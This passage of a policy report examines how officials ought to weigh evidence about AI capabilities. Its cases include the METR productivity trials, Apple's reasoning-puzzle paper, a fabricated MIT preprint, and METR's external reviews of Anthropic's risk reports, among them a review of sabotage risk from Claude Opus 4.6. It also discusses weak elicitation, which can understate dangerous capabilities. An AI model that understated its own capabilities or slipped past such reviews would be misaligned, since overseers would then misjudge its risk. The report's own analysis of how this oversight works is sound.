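News coverage soon dropped the context anyway. Fortune wrote that the research "challenges the dominant narrative of AI driving a workplace efficiency boost", a broad conclusion to draw from 16 programmers. In July 2026, more than a year after the trial ended, a news digest on Sina carried the headline *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), or "Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%". Neither the headline nor the summary gave the date of the test. The headline also misstated the result, since people who take 19% longer get about 16% less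 done per hour. A brief search found no testimony that cites the trial, so its known influence is on public argument rather than policy.

A developer who took part in the METR study wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

### The follow-up and later evidence

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the data were unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants did not submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without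 it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, since the missing tasks were the ones where AI would have helped most, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. Some posts nonetheless claimed that the new study had found an 18% productivity boost, and Bowley (2026) corrected them in *METR's developer productivity research*.

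Other evidence from 2026 also points to gains, though their size is unclear. In a METR (2026) survey, 349 technical workers gave median estimates that AI made them three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. The original trial is a good reason to distrust such answers. METR (2026) also used transcripts to estimate time savings for seven of its own staff, which ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold on tasks done with a coding agent. METR considers these estimates a soft upper bound on the real benefit.

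The broadest of these studies, Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), covers 718 firms. AI assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, reviewing the code became a bottleneck, as reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* also reports much more code without a matching rise in new software.

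An official writing in December 2026 therefore has no good basis for claiming that AI still slows programmers down. The trial's other finding, that people misjudge how much AI helps them, is probably less outdated because it is about people. It also applies to surveys in which civil servants report how many hours a chatbot saves them.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by researchers at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), made a much broader claim about what AI can't do. The researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

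The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning helped them on puzzles of medium difficulty, but their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point they also began to reason less, although they were well below their output limits. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". That month the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, asked in his newsletter whether the paper was a "knockout blow" for them.

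Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply dated 10 June 2025, attributed the models' failures to the design of the test. Its strongest objection concerns a river-crossing puzzle in which pairs of people share a boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team counted the models' answers as failures. Those cases provide no evidence about the models' abilities, but the objection doesn't explain failures on smaller crossings or on the other puzzles.

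Lawsen's objection about length is weaker. The models had to write out every move, at roughly ten tokens each, and two of the main models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. The last column below shows the chance of a perfect solution for an imaginary model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
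| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

A small, constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse. But most of the models failed before nine disks, well short of the token limit, where even a model with that error rate would usually succeed. Lawsen acknowledges these early failures and suggests that the models chose to stop, citing a replication in which one wrote that it would stop to keep the answer short. That may explain some of the failures, but a single replication isn't enough to explain them all.

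Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Their accuracy was very high, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it. Apple's result matters to an office that needs a model to write out thousands of exact steps itself, but an office that lets the model write and run code would still get the right answer.

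The broad conclusion that models are generally unable to plan is hard to reconcile with later results. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra was completing software tasks that take a person about a working week. However, the model could use tools on those tasks, so the results do not show that it could write out a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution move by move.

### Why inability is hard to prove

A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a claim that it can't covers every prompt, tool and setting, including those nobody has tried. To illustrate how much these choices could matter, Gringras and Salahshoor start with a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades, such as using an older model or removing reasoning and tools, to reach about 10%. Only three of the downgrades use direct measurements, and each of those also changes the model, so the example roughly illustrates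 elicitation gaps but doesn't estimate their size.

Even under fixed conditions, a run of failures does not prove that the success rate is zero, just as 300 successes in a row do not rule out a failure rate of up to 1%. After n independent failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. If all 25 failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 11%. A rate that low would be useless for issuing benefit payments, but it might be enough for someone who can retry many times and easily recognize a right answer.

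The same arithmetic limits what a successful demonstration can prove. A model that succeeds on its only attempt may have a true success rate as low as 5%, and models that answer correctly once often fail when testers repeat or reword the question. A study that finds no benefit from AI also does not prove that there is none, as the wide interval in the novice laboratory trial showed.

A claim that AI cannot do a task is more convincing when the testers use the strongest models available, confirm that the task has a solution, and let someone who expects the model to succeed choose the prompts and tools. If the model still fails, an official can reasonably rely on the result for a while. In the Apple dispute, the only permanent inability is getting the six pairs across the river, which is mathematically impossible for any person or machine.

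### What peer review costs and adds

The best models improve by 12.5 index points a year, so a six-month review adds about six points to the gap between the tested model and the best one. The audit's 10.45-point gap excludes this delay because it was measured on the day of the test. By publication day the gap is closer to 15 points, or about 14 months of progress, and it keeps growing while officials cite the paper.

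Careful journals seem to improve reporting. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an earlier review in which 51% of 159 medical papers in leading journals gave the date of the test, compared with 28% of the medical papers in their own audit. Leading journals may attract more careful authors, but an editor can easily require a date.

Informal criticism is faster but less dependable. Lawsen pointed out the unsolvable puzzles within ten days of the Apple paper's release, but the reply, most of which Claude Opus wrote, contained mistakes that readers had to correct.

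Six months is too long to wait for evidence about what current models can do. Waiting makes more sense for findings that newer models are unlikely to change, such as how people misjudge how much AI helps them or whether a test measures what it should. Journals could make results less outdated by asking authors to rerun the main test on a current model just before publication. That would be easy for a set of puzzles but impractical for a trial with paid developers.

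### Questions about model, date and settings

- Which exact model did the researchers test, and could they have used a stronger one that day?
- When did they run the test? The publication date may be a year later.
- Was reasoning mode on, and which tools and documents did the model have? An agency that would supply more should expect different results.
- Could anyone have solved all the tasks, and did the scoring separate wrong answers from refusals and answers that were cut short?
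- How many attempts are behind the word "can" or "cannot"?
- Has anyone repeated the test with a current model? If the tasks are public, the agency may be able to do it in an afternoon.

If nobody can answer the first two questions, the official should leave the claim out of any statement about present AI. If both can be answered but nobody has repeated the test, the official can still report the finding in the past tense, giving the model's name and the date.

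## Findings that outsiders cannot check

When researchers state which model they tested, when, and how, someone else can repeat the test on a newer model. For some findings, outsiders can't do this. In rare cases the researcher made up the data. More often the paper leaves out the method, or a developer holds back the evidence because it is dangerous or commercially valuable. In each case an official may see a precise number with no way to examine it, but the right response depends on the reason.

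### The Toner-Rodgers preprint

In late 2024, a second-year doctoral student in economics at MIT released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024). The paper described a randomized experiment with 1,018 scientists at a large US company, which it did not name. From May 2022, the company had supposedly given its research teams an AI tool for designing new materials, in three waves about six months apart. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

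The supposed data were unusually rich. They included 1.6 million entries from the scientists' activity logs, laboratory measurements of the new compounds, the company's spending on wages and equipment, and survey responses from 447 of the scientists.

Two of MIT's leading economists praised the work, with Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu calling it "fantastic" and David Autor saying he was "floored". Dugan and Lahart report in their Wall Street Journal investigation, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, that the paper was well received at a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar in November 2024 and cited in testimony to Congress that month.

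On 5 January 2025, Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, emailed Autor and Acemoglu to question the paper's integrity. He thought the technology was too advanced for its supposed date, and he knew of only two US materials companies, 3M and Corning, that employed so many scientists. At the end of the month, Corning filed a complaint about the web address corningresearch.com, which Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered. The two professors took the case to MIT's discipline committee in February.

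On 16 May, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. MIT has kept the details of its review confidential, citing student privacy law. Corning and 3M both told the Journal that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. He told fellow students that the data were real but the agreement to use them was fake. Dugan and Lahart conclude that the whole study was apparently invented. They also found that a draft from April 2024 put the scientists in 421 teams, while one from September put them in 221.

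### Two official citations and one correction

Both of the best-known official citations came after Elkan's email but before MIT's announcement. On 27 March 2025, the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, published *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*, a short paper on three studies. It presented the 44% as an established result and did not mention that the study behind it was unreviewed. That study mattered to the paper's argument because the other two had found that AI helped less experienced workers most, and it was the only one that pointed the other way.

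Five days later, European Central Bank (ECB) president Lagarde drew the same contrast in a Frankfurt speech, *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025). She cited the preprint as one of three newer studies in which high performers gained most, and concluded that AI would probably increase inequality among workers.

MIT kept its investigation confidential, so neither institution could have learned of it from public sources. Confidentiality protects students from false accusations, but here it meant that officials had no warning for more than four months after Elkan's email.

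The Congressional Research Service dated its correction 16 May, the day of MIT's statement. It removed the study, changed "three" case studies to "two", and added a note that names the paper and quotes MIT. But it left in the summary's original conclusion that the findings "highlight how much is still unknown" about which workers AI will affect most, although the two remaining studies agree with each other.

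In July 2026, the ECB's website still carried the speech with its original footnote and no correction. The bank has a reason not to rewrite the record of a speech, but it could add a note. Lagarde's point would still hold, though less strongly, because the other two studies, of entrepreneurs and investing, don't depend on the MIT paper. Both documents cited the preprint, but neither shows that anyone relied on it for a decision.

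### Who could have spotted the problem

A reader without special training could have asked why a company would run an expensive experiment on a thousand of its own scientists and then give the results to a student. As Elkan pointed out, a company with such a valuable tool should have been boasting about it. The reader might also have wondered which company it was, since so few could fit the description.

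The results were also suspiciously tidy. On the day of MIT's announcement, a materials scientist noted in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* that almost every measure improved clearly, including the quality and novelty of the materials. The company also laid off staff just after the main period of analysis, and the scientists with the weakest judgement were by far the most likely to lose their jobs, as the paper's theory would predict. Real trials seldom produce such tidy results. But none of these signs proves fraud, because companies sometimes share data with economists on condition of anonymity, and honest research sometimes produces clear results.

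Other signs took an expert to notice. According to the same post, comparing crystal structures is difficult even for materials scientists, yet an economics student had apparently done it without help and described it in little detail. A single scale of novelty also made little sense for materials as different as metal alloys and polymers. The graph of the results looked strikingly like one from a study of new drugs that the paper cited.

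A statistician could have found an error in the table that compares the three groups of scientists before they received the tool. Polymer specialists made up 21% of one group and 33% of another. The table lists the largest gap between groups as 0.04 standard deviations, but those percentages imply a gap of about 0.27. Honest papers also contain mistakes like this, but the error would have been a good reason to ask for the data.

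Journal review might not have caught the problem. Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the field's leading journals, and claimed on a personal website that the journal had invited a revision. The materials scientist thinks the paper would have been published if it had attracted less attention, because its worst errors were outside economics. According to the journalism network GIJN, reviewers also typically assume that research is real and don't look for fraud.

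Asking the company directly would have been a better test, provided that the journal found the contact details itself. Someone who controlled corningresearch.com could have sent emails that seemed to come from Corning. An official who wants to confirm where data came from should likewise call the company's published telephone number rather than use a contact the researcher supplies.

### Developers who test their own products

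Most findings that outsiders can't check come from real experiments. But the people who ran the test often also sell the product, and their paper may not have had outside review, since businesses that cite their own research to US regulators mostly cite preprints. Officials still have to consider such work, because a developer knows its model best and may be the only one with access before release.

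Policymakers can better judge a finding if they consider which result the tester would have preferred. A high score on a test of office work helps a company sell its model. On a test of whether the model could help someone make a weapon, the company may prefer a low score, because a high one could delay the release or require expensive safeguards. A result is therefore more convincing when it goes against the tester's interest.

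Outside researchers also have interests. They may need a striking result for their careers or depend on a company for future access to its models. Toner-Rodgers had no known AI product to sell, so a declaration of financial interests might have revealed nothing.

The blogger Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually published scores from their tests for dangerous capabilities without explaining why those scores meant that a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three, yet OpenAI concluded that the model could not yet give novices meaningful help. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores.

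OpenAI's reassuring conclusion may still have been right, since the later laboratory trial with novices, which included o3, found no clear benefit from AI. But readers of OpenAI's report could not tell how the company got from expert-level scores to that conclusion.

Stein-Perlman also gives examples of weak elicitation. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised its own score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, and Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous. The examples therefore don't show how often companies reach the wrong conclusion.

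No company replied in the discussion below the post, though Anthropic had already partly answered one of the post's points. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests and 0.51 in METR's on the same group of tasks. Anthropic had written that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but, according to the post, did not explain why.

Later reviewers with much better access have made similar complaints. METR (2026) reviewed the claims about AI that automates research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people at the company used the model, and METR criticised its small sample and the framing of its questions.

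### The STREAM reporting standard

Unreported methods are the easiest of these problems to fix, because the developer already has the information. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for chemical and biological tests mentioned earlier, lists 28 items that a developer's report should contain. It was written with comments from 23 experts in government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies.

| Group | What the report should state |
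|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 items) | The capability and the threat that the test concerns; the scores that would show the model has or lacks that capability; a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and scoring (9) | The number of questions; their format and scoring method; the origin of the marking criteria and the checks on their quality. For human graders: who they were, how they graded and how far they agreed. For an AI grader: which model it was, how it graded and whether anyone compared its marks with those of people or other AI graders |
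| Elicitation (3) | The exact model version; the safeguards in force during the test and any adjustments for them; the prompts, tools and other methods used |
| Model performance (3) | Typical and best scores; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline (5) | With a human baseline: who took part and how the developer recruited them; their scores and any differences from the AI's test; the conditions and incentives they worked under. Without one: the reason, and another point of comparison |
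| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it; results that would prove it wrong, and whether the developer registered these in advance; predictions for the near future; the time available to study the results before release; any notable disagreements about them |

Each item earns one point, half a point or nothing. Some items are alternatives to each other, so a test with human graders and a human baseline has to meet 23 of the 28.

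The second item addresses the gap that Stein-Perlman found between scores and conclusions. In the standard's invented example, science undergraduates score 60% on a test about solving laboratory problems. The developer states in advance that a model scoring below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, since the test is easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60% would be poor evidence that the model has that skill, because the model might just be good at multiple-choice questions, so the developer would have to test it further.

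The developer may leave out dangerous or commercially sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms in the report that it received them. Everything else has to be in the report, so a link to another paper earns no points.

A high score means only that the developer described its test well, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if it is fully described. The standard also covers benchmarks, and warns that following it isn't enough for uplift trials. Even with a complete report, outsiders may be unable to repeat the test because they may lack access to the model version the developer used.

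### Evidence that companies withhold

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 went much deeper than most outside reviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

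METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. On one measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

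Outsiders can't fully check how METR reached its overall estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help other developers move faster. Withholding them serves the company's commercial interest, but the argument is also a reasonable safety argument for anyone who worries about a race between developers.

METR negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. An official should treat the estimate as informed expert opinion, giving it more weight than Anthropic's word alone but less than a result that other researchers have reproduced.

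The uncertainty in METR's estimate is also easily lost when others summarize it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) left the words "well-specified tasks" out of its summary of the main finding and called the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval. That range was METR's judgement, whereas the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 was calculated from one index.

### What an outside reviewer can add

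Comparing public and private documents shows why access is valuable. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered this more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

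The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close the figure was to two and how unsure the company was. No outsider could have known this without seeing the private version. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

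Outside reviews differ in whether they assess what a company withholds from the public. For a March 2026 review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and also reviewed the redactions made for the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a narrower review of the February risk report, explains that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence and that METR did not judge whether leaving it out was appropriate. Officials should ask for reviews that assess what was withheld, because a company that decides what to withhold can also hide embarrassing findings.

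Even a reviewer with good access depends on the company to provide complete and accurate records. But such access is no longer rare. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### An unpublished government framework

Governments keep their evaluation methods secret too. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reported in September that the US government was using an unpublished security framework to decide which frontier models developers could release. The legal nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the framework under freedom of information law and sued to get it. The government sent 132 pages of records but redacted almost everything of substance.

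Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secret criteria invite corruption and abuse, as well as mistakes that openness could prevent. Marcus criticizes the policy, but the blank pages support the complaint that the public can't see how it works.

There are good reasons to keep parts of a government's testing framework secret. Developers could train their models on published test questions, and attackers might learn from detailed results where a model is most useful to them. These reasons apply much less to the criteria. An examination board can publish its syllabus and pass mark without revealing next year's questions, and a government could likewise publish the risks it tests for, the level that would block a release, and how a developer can appeal. Without that information, an official in another country can't tell what passing the US review means.

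### Four ways to check a finding

"Independently checked" can mean anything from a brief look at a spreadsheet to a new experiment. The four main kinds of checking appear below, from weakest to strongest.

| What outsiders do | What it can rule out | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the open data | Crude inventions, impossible values and totals that don't match | Someone may have invented the data carefully or collected them badly |
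| Rerun the code on the same data | Calculation errors and undisclosed steps between the data and the result | The data themselves |
| Replicate the study with new data and the same method | Invented results and most results due to chance | The method, which may mislead everyone who uses it |
| Test the same claim in a different way | Results that depend on the quirks of one method | Both tests may share a blind spot, and if they disagree, the reason may be unclear |

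If Toner-Rodgers had published invented data along with working code, rerunning the code would have reproduced the 44% exactly. Repeating the study would have exposed the problem, but that required another company with hundreds of scientists and a similar tool. Replication is far cheaper for most AI benchmarks. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half of GPT-4's bar exam and got almost the same score. This rules out an invented result, but the exam could still be a poor test of legal work.

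The biology studies show the value of testing a claim in a different way. Repeating the written questions with new novices would probably have confirmed that AI helps people answer them, but only the laboratory trial could show that AI did not clearly improve practical work.

A replication can fail without fraud, because the developer may have changed the model since the first test or the second team may have used weaker prompts. When a company redacts its published evidence, an outside evaluator can usually inspect the company's data and redo some calculations, but a true replication would require running the company's research again. An official can instead look for a different test that uses public information, such as the models' scores on outside benchmarks.

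### Questions about provenance and interests

- Where did the data come from, and has the company or institution that supplied them confirmed this directly? If the source is anonymous, someone independent should know its name.
- Has anyone outside the research team seen the raw data? Praise from a famous adviser doesn't count unless the adviser examined them.
- Who paid for the work, who provided access to the model, and which result would each of them have preferred?
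- Could the developer delay, edit or block publication? If so, was the evaluator free to disclose the changes and any disagreement?
- What is missing from the public version, why, and which conclusions depend on it?
- Which of the four kinds of checking has anyone done, and on which version of the model?
- Who will tell the official if the finding collapses? An agency that keeps a list of the studies it has cited can correct its documents within days, as the Congressional Research Service did.

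## How strong the evidence must be for each kind of decision

How much evidence officials need depends on what they intend to do with it. A preprint that nobody has checked can justify asking a company a question, but even a replicated experiment may not justify a permanent ban. Regulators, judges, doctors and climate scientists set standards for such choices long before language models existed, and journal publication alone does not meet any of those standards.

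### What existing rules would do with a preprint

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises US federal agencies for the president, set the main federal rule in December 2004. Its *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) requires an agency to have specialists review "influential scientific information" before publishing it as the agency's own position. Information is influential if it will have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or business decisions. The rule doesn't cover a preprint on a public server. But if an agency bases an influential factual conclusion on one, it has to arrange a review or show that an earlier review was good enough. The rigor of journal reviews varies greatly, so OMB doesn't accept publication alone as proof of adequate review.

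OMB sets stricter requirements for scientific assessments that could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, or that are novel, controversial or precedent-setting, as many government assessments of advanced AI would be. With rare exceptions, the agency must use reviewers from outside its own staff. It must give them access to key studies, data and models, which journal referees often lack, and publish their report and its reply. OMB also tells agencies to weigh the benefits of review against the drawbacks of delay, and it exempts urgent health and safety findings. For a single preprint, an agency could ask a few experts for written opinions, which is usually faster than convening a panel.

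The bulletin binds executive agencies but not Congress, so it would not have covered the Senate staff's figure of 97 million lost jobs or Senator Manchin's use of the MIT chatbot exercise. The Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* reports that when OMB released its first draft, some observers feared a central review system that politicians or regulated companies could control. OMB substantially revised the draft before issuing the final version.

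Critics have similar worries about *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), the executive order on science that President Trump signed in May 2025. The order lists peer review as one of nine criteria for good science, alongside reproducibility, transparency and freedom from conflicts of interest. Federal employees must weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance, with peer review as only one factor. They could therefore give more weight to an unreviewed benchmark paper with public tasks and code than to a journal article with secret data.

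Two of the order's provisions could matter a great deal for AI. Agencies may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires it or the assumptions are otherwise pertinent. An official could use this wording to dismiss the risk of a rare catastrophe, although "pertinent" leaves room to consider it. Agency heads decide whether the order applies to national security work, which may include much of the government's testing for biological and cyber risks.

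A senior appointee in each agency, often a political one, handles alleged violations. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, argue that agencies have used the standard's vagueness to justify removing scientific information from public view. They work for a group that monitors environmental data, and they object to how agencies apply the criteria, which are mostly sensible.

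The Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025, which the House has passed, would require agencies to put the critical facts and citations behind their rules and guidance in the public record, according to congress.wiki. This could make it easier to see which studies an agency relied on. The site lists no progress on the bill after February 2026.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested that federal judges assess expert testimony by asking whether the expert's theory can be tested and has been, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether standards govern its use, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether they generally accept it. The Court did not require publication, partly because some sound ideas are too new to have appeared in a journal. An expert able to defend a preprint could therefore present its findings to a jury. In *General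 Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. An expert who inferred from GPT-4's bar exam score that it could practise law would probably face that objection.

Medical panels that write treatment guidelines often use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the whole body of evidence on an outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Randomized trials start at high and observational studies at low. Panels then lower the rating for bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, signs of unpublished studies, or indirectness, which means that the studies covered different people or treatments from those in question. Journal review is not one of the factors. A benchmark score offered as evidence about a job would be rated lower for indirectness, and the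 laboratory trial with biology novices would be rated lower for imprecision. GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation, so a panel may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if a patient would otherwise probably die.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives priority to peer-reviewed work, but its authors may use other reports if they assess the quality and make copies available to reviewers. The IPCC tightened its procedures after its 2007 assessment wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim taken from a report by the conservation group WWF. In its most recent full assessment, authors could cite a submitted paper in drafts but had to drop it if no journal had accepted it by a cut-off date. That works for climate science, where an assessment takes several years, but a similar rule in AI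 would leave out most evidence about current models.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore accepted unreviewed sources. Its 96 experts looked for six signs of quality: the work is original, engages with earlier research, discusses objections in good faith, explains and questions its methods, states its limits, and has influenced other scientists. These signs are reasonable in a fast-moving field, but none requires anyone to confirm that the data exist, and the withdrawn MIT preprint would have done well on several. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside every reference published by an AI company or written mostly by company authors, so readers can see where a claim depends on a developer's own research.

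NIST's early 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmark tests covers how to choose a test, run it and report the result. It is voluntary and doesn't set the score at which an official should act.

### The dispute over waiting for evidence

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, undergo audits and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public, so he did not oppose all early action.

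In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any mental work), because there are no past cases to check such an estimate against. They still favour government measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

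Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, wrote in a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

Casper and colleagues answer that too high a standard can prevent officials from ever getting the evidence. Companies control much of that evidence and have reasons not to collect it. Lawyers commonly advise firms against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer might later show the document to a jury. A dangerous system can also look safe until it fails, as the space shuttle Challenger did through nine successful flights. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

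Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits food makers. Process rules govern how developers do their work and often require them to record or disclose something, as food makers must disclose nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In their February 2025 table, the European Union had fully met nine of these goals, while the United States and the United Kingdom had each met one by setting up a government AI institute.

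The tobacco comparison shows that industries have abused calls for evidence, but it doesn't show that Newsom or Narayanan did. The argument about incentives is stronger because it explains why waiting might never produce the evidence. Casper and colleagues are less convincing on costs. They call the harm from unnecessary registration "practically negligible" without estimating it, and independent audits cost much more than registration. The two kinds of rule can also overlap, since requiring an audit before release has the same effect as a ban if no auditor will approve the model.

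Despite their opposing slogans, the two sides partly agree. Bommasani's group has since recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Policy would then generate evidence as well as use it, as Casper and colleagues also want. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all helped to write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Their positions are compatible with a disclosure rule before anyone has proved harm. Their disagreement over how much evidence a restriction needs is harder to resolve.

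### A break-even calculation

A simple rule gives a first answer. Officials should act if

p × L × e > C

where p is the probability of the harm over a given period, L is the loss if it happens, e is the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and C is the cost of the measure over the same period. Suppose that a harm would cost $10 billion and that a testing rule would prevent a fifth of the loss at a cost of $50 million. The rule breaks even when p equals C / (L × e), which is $50 million divided by $2 billion, or 2.5%. Officials could therefore be right to adopt it while thinking that the harm will probably never happen. They also don't need an exact value for p, only good reason to think it is above 2.5%.

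| Measure against a $10 billion harm | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rule | $50 million | 20% | 2.5% |
| Disclosure rule | $5 million | 2% | 2.5% |
| Ban | $1.5 billion | 60% | 25% |

The disclosure rule costs a tenth as much as the testing rule but has the same threshold, because it also prevents a tenth as much harm. A low cost therefore isn't enough to justify a measure. Officials also need evidence that the measure would work, which studies of what a model can do rarely provide.

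Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody may know whether p is above or below the threshold. This problem is most serious for extreme harms. With a loss of $10 trillion, the testing rule's threshold would be 0.0025%, and no study could distinguish that probability from one ten times smaller. The formula would then seem to justify almost any precaution, including two that contradict each other. For such harms, officials do better to look for measures, such as checks on synthetic DNA orders, that would also help against more ordinary dangers.

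People also dispute the costs. Developers know best what compliance would cost them, but they have a reason to exaggerate. Supporters of a rule may forget the value of the products it would delay. If the testing rule really cost $500 million, the threshold would be 25%. The formula also doesn't show who pays, so a rule can pass the test even if the people who pay for it get none of the benefit.

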